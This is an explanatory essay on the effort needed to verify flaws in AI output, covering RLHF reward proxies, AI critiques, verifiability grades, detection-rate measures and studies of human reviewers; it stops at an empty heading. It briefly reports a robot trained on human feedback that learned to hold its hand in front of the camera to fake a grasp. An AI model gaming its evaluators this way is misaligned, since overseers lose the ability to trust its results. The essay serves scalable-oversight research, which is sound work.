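# How much time, expertise and tooling it takes to verify flaws in AI output

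## What does it mean for a flaw to be verifiable by degrees?

Verifying an AI system's output means establishing whether it is sound. The output may be a summary, a computer program, a legal memo or a mathematical proof. The evaluator is the person or team who judges it, together with any help they have. A flaw is any property of the output that would make an evaluator who knew everything relevant judge it less favourably, such as a false statement, a bug or an important omission. Some flaws take seconds to confirm, others take a week's work or a specialist, and some are flaws that nobody knows how to confirm. These differences matter to developers because they use people's judgements to train their systems and to decide whether to rely on the results.

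### How human judgements train a model

The best-known way of training on human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences between outputs and fit a second model to them, the reward model, which scores any output. Finally, they adjust the first model, known as the policy, to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

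A common form of reward model treats the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B as 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Suppose evaluators prefer A in three comparisons out of four. The best-fitting scores then put A ahead by the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. If the evaluators missed a flaw in A that would have made them reject it, A's score is still 1.1 higher, and training moves the policy towards answers like A, including the flaw. Lambert therefore calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective".

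OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early example of this problem. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots by showing a person two short video clips at a time and asking which came closer to the goal. About 900 such choices, which took less than an hour of one person's time, were enough to teach a backflip. But a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on video. The researchers then added thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth. This made the flaw easier to see, even though the evaluators were no more skilled than before.

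RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert describes it alongside reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits domains such as mathematics and code, where software can often score an answer. Preference training still covers qualities that are hard to quantify, where much depends on what the evaluator notices.

### Finding a flaw and confirming one

A critique is a written statement that an output has a particular flaw. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to write critiques, and people who had these critiques identified about 50% more flaws. In one example, a model was asked to summarise the setting of a story about a quiet king, and it described a medieval kingdom. The passage ends with thanks to "Minecraft Steve", and the critique pointed out that the setting is a video game.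 The critique gives an evaluator one thing to look for, where they would otherwise have to read the passage with every possible mistake and omission in mind.

Confirming a flaw that someone has pointed out can be easier than finding one that nobody has. Saunders and colleagues give the standard example that checking a reported bug in a program is easier than discovering it, and one of their artificial tasks shows why. The model receives a logical formula built from short clauses and must assign true or false to each variable so that every clause holds. A critique names a clause that fails. If a formula had 100 clauses, an evaluator without a critique might have to check all 100 before finding the bad one, while an evaluator with the critique would only have to look up three values. Showing that the answer has no flaw would also require checking all 100, so clearing an output is closer in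 effort to finding a flaw than to confirming one.

The longer the work, the harder it is to verify as a whole compared with verifying a single flaw in it. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts certifying a 50-page proof, which may be infeasible, with checking whether one disputed step follows from the step before, which is often manageable. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference by having the same AI model judge either whole attempted solutions to research-level mathematics problems or single alleged errors in them. The model's AUROC was 0.68 for whole solutions and 0.90 for single errors. AUROC is the chance that a verifier ranks a randomly chosen bad case below a randomly chosen good one, and guessing would score 0.5. The model was deliberately weak and the two tasks involved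 different sets of cases, so these results support the claim that single errors are easier to verify but give little indication of how much easier they are for human evaluators.

An alleged error may not exist, and checking a false claim also takes the evaluator time. Nie and colleagues built their system to classify alleged errors as nonexistent, minor or substantial.

### The grades of verifiability

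The difficulty of verifying a flaw is the minimum time, money, expertise and tooling an evaluator needs to confirm it with a stated reliability. The definition must include reliability because becoming fairly sure usually takes fewer resources than becoming almost certain.

According to *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026), verification includes identifying the central claims, locating the evidence for each, recovering unstated assumptions and checking that the evidence supports the claims. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026), in *Managing Verification Debt*, add reproducing a result, consulting another expert and running an experiment. They also warn against judging the effort required by the length of the output. A brief reply can contain an assumption that takes days to investigate, and a long synthesis of familiar material can be easy to assess.

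*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) expresses verifiability as a single number between 0 and 1, the degree to which correctness can be checked automatically. This number helps in estimating how much human effort a task will still need. It is less useful to an evaluator, because a flaw that any reader sees in two minutes and a flaw that nobody can see may both score near zero if software catches neither.

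The table uses bands of effort instead. The sudoku and the diet come from Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. The research paper comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), in which Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave AI agents six days to answer the central question of an unpublished study, then had the study's authors review the result. The proof represents the mistakes that Nie and colleagues' system found in 11 mathematical preprints from OpenAI, which human experts then confirmed.

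| Grade | A flaw of this grade | What confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds, for anyone | A completed sudoku has two sevens in one row | Looking at the row |
| Minutes of reading | A summary omits that the story takes place in a video game | Reading the passage |
| Hours of work | A long essay misreports many of its sources | Opening each source and comparing |
| Specialist knowledge | A step in a research-level proof does not follow | A mathematician from that field |
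| A software tool | A program gives a wrong result for an empty list | Running a test |
| Outside consultation | An AI-written paper presents a weak negative result as a finding | Review by researchers who have spent months on the same question |
| Only by watching consequences | A recommended diet of bison and broccoli does people harm | Following a population for years |
| No known procedure | A memo wrongly claims that a firm would have failed under another strategy | Nothing anyone knows of: the years cannot be rerun |

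The rows are only roughly in order. A test may run in a second and settle a question that would take hours of reading, but someone needs the tool, the skill to use it and the right test. A flaw belongs in the row for the least demanding method that can settle whether it is real.

Work done in advance can also make a flaw easier to verify. Wei points out that an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and that test cases with good coverage do much the same for code. Somebody has to write the tests, but only once. Poor presentation makes verification harder. *Epistemic Infrastructures* observes that each new reader has to reconstruct the argument again.

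Flaws in the same output can differ in how hard they are to verify, so an output as a whole doesn't have a grade either. Wei says that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram is working. That is true if the flaw is a page that fails to load, but a layperson could use the site for years without finding a security hole.

### One report, several grades

In July 2025 an Australian government department published a 237-page report on the computer systems that apply automatic penalties to welfare recipients. The consultancy Deloitte had written it for 440,000 Australian dollars. Christopher Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, found up to 20 errors in it, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2025). A corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used a generative AI system in writing the report. Deloitte did not answer when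 the Associated Press asked whether AI had generated the errors, so AI is the likely source but not a confirmed one.

The first error Rudge noticed in the report was a book credited to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at his university. He had never heard of the book, and its subject seemed to lie outside her field, so he "instantaneously knew" that something was wrong. To check the book, a reader from outside the field would need some minutes with a library catalogue and, since catalogues have gaps, perhaps an email to Crawford.

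Errors in the same report can differ in how hard they are to verify. The Nightly's *Law lecturer Christopher Rudge slams Deloitte's government-funded report written with AI* mentions that the report misspelt the surname of a Federal Court judge, Jennifer Davies, which anyone can look up. The report also attributed words to her that she never wrote. To confirm that, a reader has to find the judgment and search its text, which takes minutes with ordinary software. Checking whether the report misstated what the court decided is harder and requires someone who knows how to read a judgment. Rudge thought such a misstatement was the more serious problem because the department relied on the report for its account of the law.

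Rudge had also noticed that the report used colleagues' books to support conclusions inconsistent with their work. Confirming this means reading the books with enough background to recognise the mismatch, or asking the colleagues. He further accused Deloitte's authors of citing works they had not read. Confirming that would take working records or testimony from the team, because the text alone cannot show whether they read the works.

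The most important alleged flaw, that the report's recommendations are unreliable, remains in dispute. *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025) quotes Deloitte's assurance that the corrections did not affect the findings or recommendations, and the department agreed. But in PQ Magazine's *AI errors 'star' in Deloitte report*, Rudge argues that nobody can trust recommendations that rest on a flawed and originally undisclosed method. His argument is a reason for doubt, but it does not show that any particular recommendation is bad. To show that, specialists would have to repeat the review of the computer systems, or the department would have to follow the advice and observe the results. Even then, nobody could observe what would have happened with a better report.

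The case also shows that finding a flaw can take much longer than confirming it. The report came out in July, and the press first reported its errors in late August. For weeks, a government website carried a reference to a nonexistent book that the right reader could have dismissed at a glance.

### Unaffordable and impossible checks

Asking whether a flaw is verifiable, yes or no, runs together situations that call for different responses. Let c be the verification cost of the flaw and B the checking budget, meaning the time, money, expertise and tools available for the judgement. There are three possibilities:

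- c ≤ B: the evaluator can confirm the flaw within the budget.
- B < c < ∞: the evaluator cannot confirm it now, but could at a higher cost.
- c = ∞: no amount of spending would confirm it.

Some people call a flaw verifiable only if their own staff can check it today, which groups flaws that are too expensive to check with flaws that no one knows how to check. Others mean verifiable in principle, which groups the too-expensive flaws with those their staff can already check. Both definitions obscure the flaws for which a larger budget would change the outcome. Suppose the budget is $50 per output, and one flaw costs $40 to confirm, another costs $400, and a third has no known procedure. Raising the budget to $500 makes it possible to confirm the second flaw but not the third. The ceiling, which is the boundary between what a budget can confirm and what it cannot, has moved from $50 to $500.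 Buck Shlegeris argues in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* that unaffordable checks will be a more central problem in practice than impossible ones.

Marro and colleagues build the budget into their definition of a verifier, which examines an alleged error and returns one of three verdicts: upheld, rejected or unresolved. The third verdict improves on a forced yes or no, but it covers both disputes that another day's work would settle and those that no amount of work would. Their benchmark drops unresolved cases without distinguishing between the two. They also allow critiques for obscurity, which treat an answer as flawed because it omits so many steps that nobody could check it with reasonable effort.

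The claim that no amount of effort could verify a flaw is only a judgement about present knowledge, since somebody may invent a test next year. An evaluator who has put in a lot of effort without result often cannot tell whether a little more would have been enough. Dividing the question into smaller ones does not always help. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a proposal for solving climate change. Judging it raises complex economic questions, which may in turn require predictions about the effects of climate change.

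### Whose grade is it?

The effort needed to verify a flaw always depends on both the flaw and the evaluator. Celik and Al-Hashimi note that a claim an expert assesses in minutes may take a novice days, and a researcher from another field may be unable to assess it at all. This applies to senior researchers too, since a professor can be an expert in the subject of one page but not the next.

Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) proposes experiments on tasks where human specialists succeed and unaided non-specialists fail. The non-specialist participants can't verify the flaw in a wrong answer on their own, but specialists can, so researchers can measure how far a given kind of help closes the gap between the two groups.

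Kirgis and colleagues give a more recent example, from work that takes specialists much longer. They argue that an ordinary conference reviewer, with only a few hours and no stake in the answer, may not be able to tell whether an AI-produced finding is correct, new or useful. In their study, researchers who had spent months on the same questions reviewed two papers written by AI agents. They rejected both and rated their own confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5. Such reviews take days, which is one reason the study covered only two papers. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the problem. No ordinary conference reviewers graded the papers, so a gap between the two kinds of reviewer is plausible, but the study didn't measure it.

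Because the evaluator includes any available help, changing the help can change a flaw's grade. A layperson working alone probably could not confirm the mistake in one of the flawed OpenAI preprints, however long they spent, but could do so by paying for the time of a mathematician from the right field.

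## How can the difficulty of verifying a flaw be measured?

Measuring how hard a flaw is to verify starts with the probability that people with given resources will recognize it. Suppose a critique correctly points out a dosage error in a medical summary, and a hundred nurses each get 20 minutes and a drug database to decide whether the critique is right. If 70 of them say it is, the hit rate for that flaw with those resources is 70%. Another hundred nurses get a critique that wrongly calls a correct dosage an error. If 10 of them say the critique is right, the false-alarm rate is 10%.

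A hit rate means little without the false-alarm rate. A nurse who upheld every critique would confirm every real flaw, but would be useless as an evaluator because they would also accept every mistaken critique.

### Separating ability from suspicion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, combines the two rates into one measure of ability:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

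Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.95) is 1.645. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) apply the measure to people who check work without their usual software. In their worked example, reviewers detect 50% of errors at a false-alarm rate of 5%, which gives a d′ of 1.645. If the same reviewers object more readily and accept a false-alarm rate of 20%, they detect 78.9% of errors, but their d′ stays the same. In a batch of 100 outputs, 10 of them flawed, they would catch about three more flaws and wrongly reject 13 or 14 more sound outputs.

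To detect 90% of errors while keeping false alarms at 5%, the reviewers would need a d′ of about 2.93. The square of d′ adds up across independent sources of evidence, so raising detection from 50% to 90% takes a little more than three times as much evidence. This arithmetic depends on a model in which the evidence for flawed and sound work follows two normal curves of equal width, an assumption Gan and Gan advise testing.

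The precision of a d′ estimate depends on how many flawed and sound cases the test includes. With 100 of each, the standard error on these reviewers' d′ is about 0.25. Adding 300 sound cases reduces it to 0.16, because false alarms are rare and most of the uncertainty comes from estimating their rate. A test set of mainly flawed outputs would therefore measure evaluators poorly.

### Verification cost and the ceiling

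The verification cost of a flaw follows from the two rates. Call any combination of time, skill and tools a bundle. Choose a required hit rate r and a maximum false-alarm rate α. Then:

c = the price of the cheapest bundle with a hit rate of at least r and a false-alarm rate of at most α

If no bundle meets both conditions, c is infinite. The ceiling is the point where c equals the checking budget, so it depends on r, α and the budget, and anyone who reports a ceiling should state all three.

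Nobody can test every combination of time, expertise and tooling on every flaw, so people measure a few combinations on a set of similar flaws and fit a curve to the results to estimate the rest.

### A simple detection curve

A convenient curve for the share of flaws an evaluator has caught after t hours is:

p(t) = π(1 − e^(−λt))

The plateau, π, is the share of flaws the evaluator would catch with unlimited time but no new skill or help. The speed, λ, sets how quickly the evaluator approaches the plateau, reaching half of it after 0.69/λ hours. Catching a flaw means both finding and confirming it. Flaws that critiques have already pointed out need a separate curve, which probably rises faster.

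The exponential part comes from search theory, which the mathematician Bernard Koopman and others developed for the US Navy's hunt for submarines in the Second World War. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* derives it for a searcher who follows a random path over an area A, looking for a motionless object. The searcher sees the object if and only if it lies within a strip of width W along the path. If the path has length L and is divided into n short pieces, each piece sweeps an area of WL/n, and the chance of missing the object on that piece is 1 − WL/(nA). The chance of missing it on all n pieces is (1 − WL/(nA))^n, which approaches e^(−WL/A) as n grows. The chance of detection is therefore 1 − e^(−C), where C = WL/A is the coverage. For an evaluator, λt takes the place of C.

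At a coverage of 1, the random searcher has swept an area equal to the whole search area, but has only a 63% chance of success because some of the path covers ground already searched. A searcher with the same eyesight who followed evenly spaced parallel tracks would be certain to succeed, so the random formula is a lower bound for well-organised search. An evaluator who opens every citation in order may do better than the formula predicts, catching flaws at a steady rate until the list runs out. But the Coast Guard also argues that the random formula may be the most realistic one for real operations, where navigation errors and other uncertainties disrupt the search pattern.

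The plateau has a precedent in studies of soldiers looking for military targets. *What probability distribution describes search?* (2019) uses the same curve, and its plateau is often below 1 because soldiers frequently fail to find a target even with no time limit. In one experiment, 42 observers searched 69 simulated images at each of two levels of sharpness. The sharper images raised the plateau but also lengthened the average time to find a target, because observers found difficult targets that they had missed in the blurrier images. A longer average time can therefore be a sign of better tools.

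Software engineers use a version of the curve, the Goel-Okumoto model, to predict how many faults testing will reveal. Its plateau is the number of faults that endless testing would uncover. According to *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013), the model assumes that each remaining fault has the same constant chance of being found in the next hour, so the discovery rate falls in proportion to the number of faults left.

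### A worked illustration

Suppose a generalist charges $30 an hour and has π = 0.4 and λ = 2 per hour. An expert charges $125 an hour and has π = 0.8 and λ = 1 per hour. These numbers are invented, and for simplicity both evaluators have the same acceptable false-alarm rate.

| Evaluator and time | Cost | Share of flaws caught |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist, 1 hour | $30 | 35% |
| Expert, 14 minutes | $30 | 17% |
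| Generalist, 4 hours | $120 | 40% |
| Expert, 1 hour | $125 | 51% |
| Expert, 4 hours | $500 | 79% |
| Expert, 8 hours | $1,000 | 80% |

On a budget of $30, the generalist catches twice as many flaws as the expert. Above about $86, the expert catches more, and by $120 extra time adds almost nothing to what the generalist finds. The expert's second four hours cost $500 and add less than 2 percentage points to the detection rate.

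The same numbers can be used to calculate the cost of catching a given share of the flaws. Catching 35% costs about $31 with the generalist. Catching half costs about $123 and catching three-quarters about $347, both with the expert, because the generalist can't catch that many. Neither evaluator can catch 90% alone, however long they work.

A short test could miss the difference between the generalist and the expert because their curves have the same initial slope, πλ, which is 0.8 per hour. After six minutes, the generalist has caught 7% of the flaws and the expert 8%. To estimate a plateau, researchers have to let evaluators work until the number of flaws they have caught levels off.

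The illustration also assumes that the expert catches flaws at full speed from the start, which wouldn't be true of an expert who first has to learn an unfamiliar codebase. *Improving the Testability of Object-oriented Software during Testing and Debugging Processes* (2013) describes alternative S-shaped curves for testers who become more efficient as they work, and for faults that stay hidden until someone removes other faults. On one of these curves, π(1 − (1 + λt)e^(−λt)), the expert's first hour catches 21% of the flaws instead of 51%, and the generalist becomes the better buy at $120.

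Flaws also differ in difficulty, so evaluators catch the obvious ones early and then progress slows more than a single exponential would predict. A curve fitted to the first hour can therefore underestimate the plateau.

Finally, a plateau of 40% could mean two things. Every generalist may see the same obvious 40% of flaws, so that a second would find nothing new, or each may have an independent 40% chance of seeing any given flaw, so that two would eventually catch 64%. *What probability distribution describes search?* treats its observers as independent, but acknowledges conflicting evidence on whether they are.

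### Planted flaws

All these quantities seem to require a complete list of an output's flaws, which nobody has for real work. One solution is to plant known flaws. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and ran AI review systems on them. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Rerunning the same general-purpose models revealed no more errors, but pooling the different models' results brought the total to 91, and adding two commercial review tools brought it to 93. This suggests that each model had its own plateau and that the models missed partly different errors.

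The choice of errors strongly affects such results. The models caught nearly every error in Litvak's first set, so he made harder ones, partly by deleting information from the papers. All seven errors that no system caught were omissions of this kind. He sampled errors evenly across categories, and nobody knows how closely they resemble the errors that researchers make naturally. The hit rates for real errors may therefore be very different.

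Litvak's study also does not measure the false-alarm rate. One version of GPT-5.5 made 704 comments and caught 66 of the planted errors, while Claude Opus 4.8 made 227 and caught 52. The papers already had flaws before he planted errors in them, so a comment that matched no planted error could still have been right. Without experts to check the comments, the results cannot show which model was the better reviewer.

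*To Err Is Human* (2025) reports two separate tests of an AI system that looks for mistakes in published AI papers. The researchers planted 90 mistakes in 15 papers to measure how many the system catches. They also checked by hand all 316 potential mistakes it had reported in 60 other papers to measure how often its claims are correct.

Precision is the share of reported flaws that are real. Unlike the false-alarm rate, it depends on how common flaws are. Suppose an evaluator rejects 50% of flawed outputs (its hit rate) and 5% of sound ones (its false-alarm rate). If 10% of outputs are flawed, about 53% of its rejections are justified. If 1% are flawed, only about 9% are. So when an organisation improves its AI system, its evaluators' precision will fall even if they are as good at detecting flaws as before.

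### Counting flaws by overlap

Capture-recapture estimates the number of flaws without planting any. Biologists developed it to count animals, and *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* credits Eick and colleagues with bringing it to software inspection. Two evaluators examine the same output independently. One finds n₁ flaws, the other finds n₂, and m flaws appear on both lists. If the second evaluator's finds are a fair sample of all the flaws, the first evaluator should have found the same proportion of that sample as of the whole, so m/n₂ ≈ n₁/N. The estimated total is therefore:

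N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose Ana finds 12 flaws in a report, Ben finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20 flaws. Together they have found 16, so about 4 remain. The overlap also gives their hit rates, which are 60% for Ana (6 of Ben's 10) and 50% for Ben (6 of Ana's 12).

The formula assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. If the report also contained 10 flaws that neither Ana nor Ben could recognise, their lists would not change and the estimate would still be 20, although the true number would be 30. Capture-recapture can't count flaws that none of the reviewers are able to find. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) compared several versions of the method on data from real inspections of software requirements. The estimates tended to be too low, and they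 were rather inaccurate with fewer than four inspectors. The paper recommends a version that allows some flaws to be harder to find than others.

The estimate comes out too high when evaluators look for different things. If Ana checks the law and Ben checks the statistics, only 2 flaws may appear on both lists, and the formula then gives a total of 60. This is a risk when one reviewer is a person and the other an AI system. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found that human reviewers and AI systems mostly flagged different paragraphs of the same papers. False flaw claims also raise the estimate if nobody removes them first, because they lengthen the lists and seldom appear on both.

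*Evaluation of capture recapture models* tested estimates of the number of defects in requirements documents from a university course, using naturally occurring defects. The estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two, but they were still useful for deciding whether a document needed another inspection.

Agreement between evaluators is easier to calculate than their hit rate, but less informative. *Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews* (Yang, Smart and Theron, 2023) measures agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In the paper's synthetic data, kappa was 0.65 for one review question and 0.09 for another, which suggests a problem with the second question. But evaluators who all miss the same flaw agree perfectly, so high agreement does not establish a high hit rate.

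### Later audits

An organisation can also have better-resourced auditors repeat some of the evaluators' work. The sample must include outputs that the evaluators passed, because that is where any missed flaws are. Suppose evaluators reject 60 outputs out of 1,000 and pass 940. Auditors recheck all 60 rejections and uphold 50. They also recheck 94 of the passed outputs, chosen at random, and find 5 that should have failed, which implies about 50 among all 940. The evaluators therefore caught about 50 of 100 flawed outputs, a hit rate of 50%, and wrongly rejected 10 of about 900 sound ones, a false-alarm rate of about 1%.

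These figures depend on the auditors always being right. If the auditors recognise only 80% of the flawed outputs that the original evaluators passed, there were about 62 misses and the original hit rate was closer to 45%. Auditors with the same training as the original evaluators may share their blind spots, and auditors who can see the original verdicts may defer to them. Yang and colleagues suggest measuring the influence of earlier verdicts by comparing reviewers who can see them with reviewers who can't.

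## What does more time buy?

Extra time helps evaluators most when they have not had long enough to read the work. Once they have had time to read it, the gains shrink, and in several experiments people who chose how long to spend still missed most of the flaws researchers had planted. Most of these experiments date from before 2025, and many used work written by people. They show how human checking responds to time, but not how many flaws evaluators miss in current AI output.

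### Skimming and reading

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a dataset for testing language models, provides the clearest comparison of hurried and unhurried readers. It consists of multiple-choice questions about stories and articles of roughly 4,000 words. Timed readers saw a question and its four possible answers, then had 40 seconds to skim or search the passage and 5 more to choose. Untimed readers read the whole passage and answered 20 questions about it, which they estimated took them 50 to 60 minutes.

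The timed readers chose the right answer 48.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Later, groups of three new readers, with no time limit, got 93.5% right by majority vote. Some of that gap comes from pooling three people's answers rather than from the extra time.

The researchers counted a question as hard if most of its five timed readers got it wrong but the untimed readers agreed on an answer. About half of the 6,737 questions met this test. The fresh untimed readers got 89.1% of the hard questions right, so for most of them the main obstacle was lack of time. But the researchers had already discarded 883 questions that had no agreed answer or that untimed readers judged ambiguous. The dataset therefore excludes, by design, most of the cases that careful reading can't settle, which an evaluator of AI output may still face.

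Reading a question first also makes the task more like confirming a flaw than finding one. The untimed readers could use one reading of the passage to answer 20 questions, so each question took them about three minutes, compared with a little over one minute for the timed readers. Someone who has to check only one claim about a long document may still have to read all of it.

Practice produced some of the same improvement as more time. The timed readers' accuracy rose from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, probably because they got better at searching.

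### Reading code slowly

Software engineers measure the pace of a review in lines of code per hour. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two sets of programs (371 and 246) by developers who reviewed their own work and kept records of it. The pace of review affected the share of defects they removed, even after accounting for each developer's ability. At the recommended pace of 200 lines an hour or slower, reviews caught more than half of the defects in code and nearly two-thirds of those in designs.

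Similarly, in a study by a vendor of review software, reviewers who went faster than 450 lines an hour found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases, according to the blog mikeconley.ca. CMCrossroads' *largest case study code reviews ever*, which seems to describe the same study, recommends reviewing about 200 lines at a time and never more than 400. Neither this study nor Kemerer and Paulk's assigned reviewers to a pace at random. Reviewers have to stop and write up the bugs they find, so the link between slow reviewing and finding more defects may arise partly because finding defects slows reviewers down.

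At 200 lines an hour, a 1,000-line change takes five hours to review. In the survey *Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* (2025), 84% of research software engineers said they spent no more than five hours a week on code review. One AI-written change of that size would take all their review time for the week. Starting from a ready-made review may not shorten the work. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), reviewers who received one saved no time.

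### Evaluators without a time limit

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) cites Saunders and colleagues for the finding that evaluators with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. The closest figure in Saunders and colleagues' results, however, seems to be for summaries that people wrote. The researchers asked contractors to write misleading summaries, each with a severe flaw that would take a reader a long time to detect. Other contractors then listed every flaw they could find, with no time limit, and found the intended flaw 27% of the time (±5 percentage points).

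Saunders and colleagues report that unaided evaluators found something to criticise in model-written summaries in 54% of cases, compared with 78% for evaluators who also saw AI-written critiques. The difference suggests that the unaided group missed a good deal, but it doesn't measure how often they missed critical errors. The 27% figure supports the claim that people usually miss deliberately hidden flaws, which is narrower than the claim Casper and colleagues make.

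Evaluators had "unlimited time", but their instructions were to take long enough to cover all possible critiques at least 90% of the time and to read only as much of the passage as they needed. In an earlier run of the experiment, unaided evaluators spent about six minutes on each summary. Passages in the main experiment ran to about 2,900 words, which would take more than ten minutes to read in full at an ordinary pace. If evaluators in the main experiment worked at the same speed as in the earlier run, many of them did not read the whole passage. They stopped because they thought they had finished, so the 27% is the share of flaws they caught before deciding to stop, and their detection curve could level off at a higher figure.

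People who set their own pace also vary widely in how long they take. In *Defying the Odds* (2024), 35 participants reviewed smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. The quickest took 7 minutes, the slowest took more than six hours, and the median was about 52 minutes. Five participants reported no problems. A study that reports only that its evaluators had no time limit therefore gives little idea of how much checking they did.

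In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) recorded how long 106 participants, most of them software developers, spent reviewing a code change with two planted bugs. Those who took longer were no more likely to find either bug. This is weak evidence against giving people more time, since some may have taken longer only because they found the code harder to follow. A proper test would assign review time at random.

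### Planted errors in medical papers

Some of the largest experiments on checking come from the *BMJ*, a medical journal. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) recruited 609 *BMJ* reviewers and sent them up to three papers over several months. Each paper described a randomised trial and contained nine major and five minor errors that the researchers had inserted. The reviewers had three weeks for each paper, with no limit on the hours they spent.

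The reviewers found about a third of the major errors or fewer. A later analysis, *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), gives averages of 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 out of nine for the three papers. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a review of such trials, reports that reviewers spent just under two hours on the third paper.

Some reviewers may have stopped looking once they found enough to reject the paper, but that cannot explain all the misses, because reviewers who did not recommend rejection found even fewer errors. Reviewers most often caught a biased method of assigning participants to groups. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection spotted it, compared with less than 40% of the others.

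Another *BMJ* experiment used a much shorter text. Pannell Discussions' *388. Reviewing journal articles* (2023) quotes Richard Smith, a former editor of the journal, who recalled inserting eight errors into a 600-word study and sending it to about 300 reviewers. The median reviewer spotted two, and 20% spotted none. A reviewer can read 600 words several times in 15 minutes, so lack of reading time probably doesn't explain the missed errors.

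Reviewers miss many naturally occurring errors too. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which peer reviewers found only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials.

### Why the gains shrink

Each extra hour turns up fewer flaws, partly because evaluators find the easy ones first. Suppose a report has five easy flaws and five hard ones, and in any hour an evaluator has an 80% chance of finding each remaining easy flaw and a 20% chance of finding each remaining hard one. On average, the evaluator finds 5 flaws in the first hour, 1.6 in the second and 0.8 in the third. These numbers are invented, but any mixture of easy and hard flaws gives the same pattern. With enough time the evaluator would find nearly all the flaws, about 9.5 of the ten after ten hours, but each one would take longer to find. An hour from a second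 evaluator with the same skills would help as much as another hour from the first, since the remaining flaws are equally hard for both. Rest would make no difference in this example because the evaluator never tires.

Attention also fades during a review. Fregnan and colleagues gave their participants five short files to review and varied which planted bug came first. One bug was a condition that left out a case described in the documentation. When its file came first, 34 of 56 participants (61%) found it, and when it came last, 18 of 50 (36%) did. The difference for the other bug was smaller and could easily have been chance. Most participants thought the position of the bugs had made no difference to them.

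Participants kept the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1, so the experiment can't separate the effect of tiredness from the effect of spending less time on the last file. If the evaluator is tired, more time at the end of a long session is a poor remedy. A break, or a second session that starts with the last file, should work better, although the experiment tested neither.

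A second reader should help as well. Suppose two people reviewed the code independently, in the same order, and the first bug was equally likely to be in the first file or the last. At least one of them would find it about 72% of the time, compared with 48% for one person. Reading in opposite orders would raise this only to 75%. Most of the benefit comes from adding a second reader, provided the two readers' misses are independent.

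Curators at the Immune Epitope Database copy experimental results out of immunology papers, and their records show what a second reader can catch. *A behind‐the‐scenes tour of the IEDB curation process* examined 97 papers that one curator had entered and a colleague had then reviewed. The colleague found more than very minor issues in 72 of them. Of the 192 issues in total, 74 were data in the paper that the first curator had left out. The first curator most likely overlooked these data, since a curator who knows what belongs in the database can probably recognise such an omission once it is pointed out.

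More time cannot help evaluators who lack the knowledge to recognise a flaw. The best evidence that this knowledge matters comes from the *BMJ* trial, in which Schroter and colleagues also trained some of the reviewers through a one-day workshop or a self-study package. On the next paper, untrained reviewers found 2.13 of the nine major errors, compared with 2.96 for the workshop group and 3.14 for the self-study group. The trained reviewers spent no longer on the paper, so the gain came from knowing what to look for. They still missed about two-thirds of the errors. About six months later, their advantage had shrunk and was no longer statistically significant, partly because the untrained group had improved.

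A reader who knows different things might catch these flaws, but rest or a second reader with the same gaps in knowledge would not help much. In two trials covered by *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, adding a statistician to the reviewers improved the final manuscripts, while trials of a reporting checklist found no clear effect. For software, *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) describes research by Porter and colleagues in which the reviewers' expertise best predicted how many defects they found, and changing the review procedure had a negligible effect.

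More time may not help when material is missing. The commentary *(Errors in statistical tests)3* points out that peer reviewers seldom have a study's data or analysis code, so they can't check the most important parts of the analysis. The same applies to an evaluator who receives an AI system's finished report without the underlying files.

An organisation can find out which remedy it needs by showing evaluators the flaws they missed. If they see at once that a flaw is real, more time, a break or a second reader might have helped. If they still can't tell after studying it, they need training, a specialist or better access to the underlying material.

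## What do costlier second audits find?

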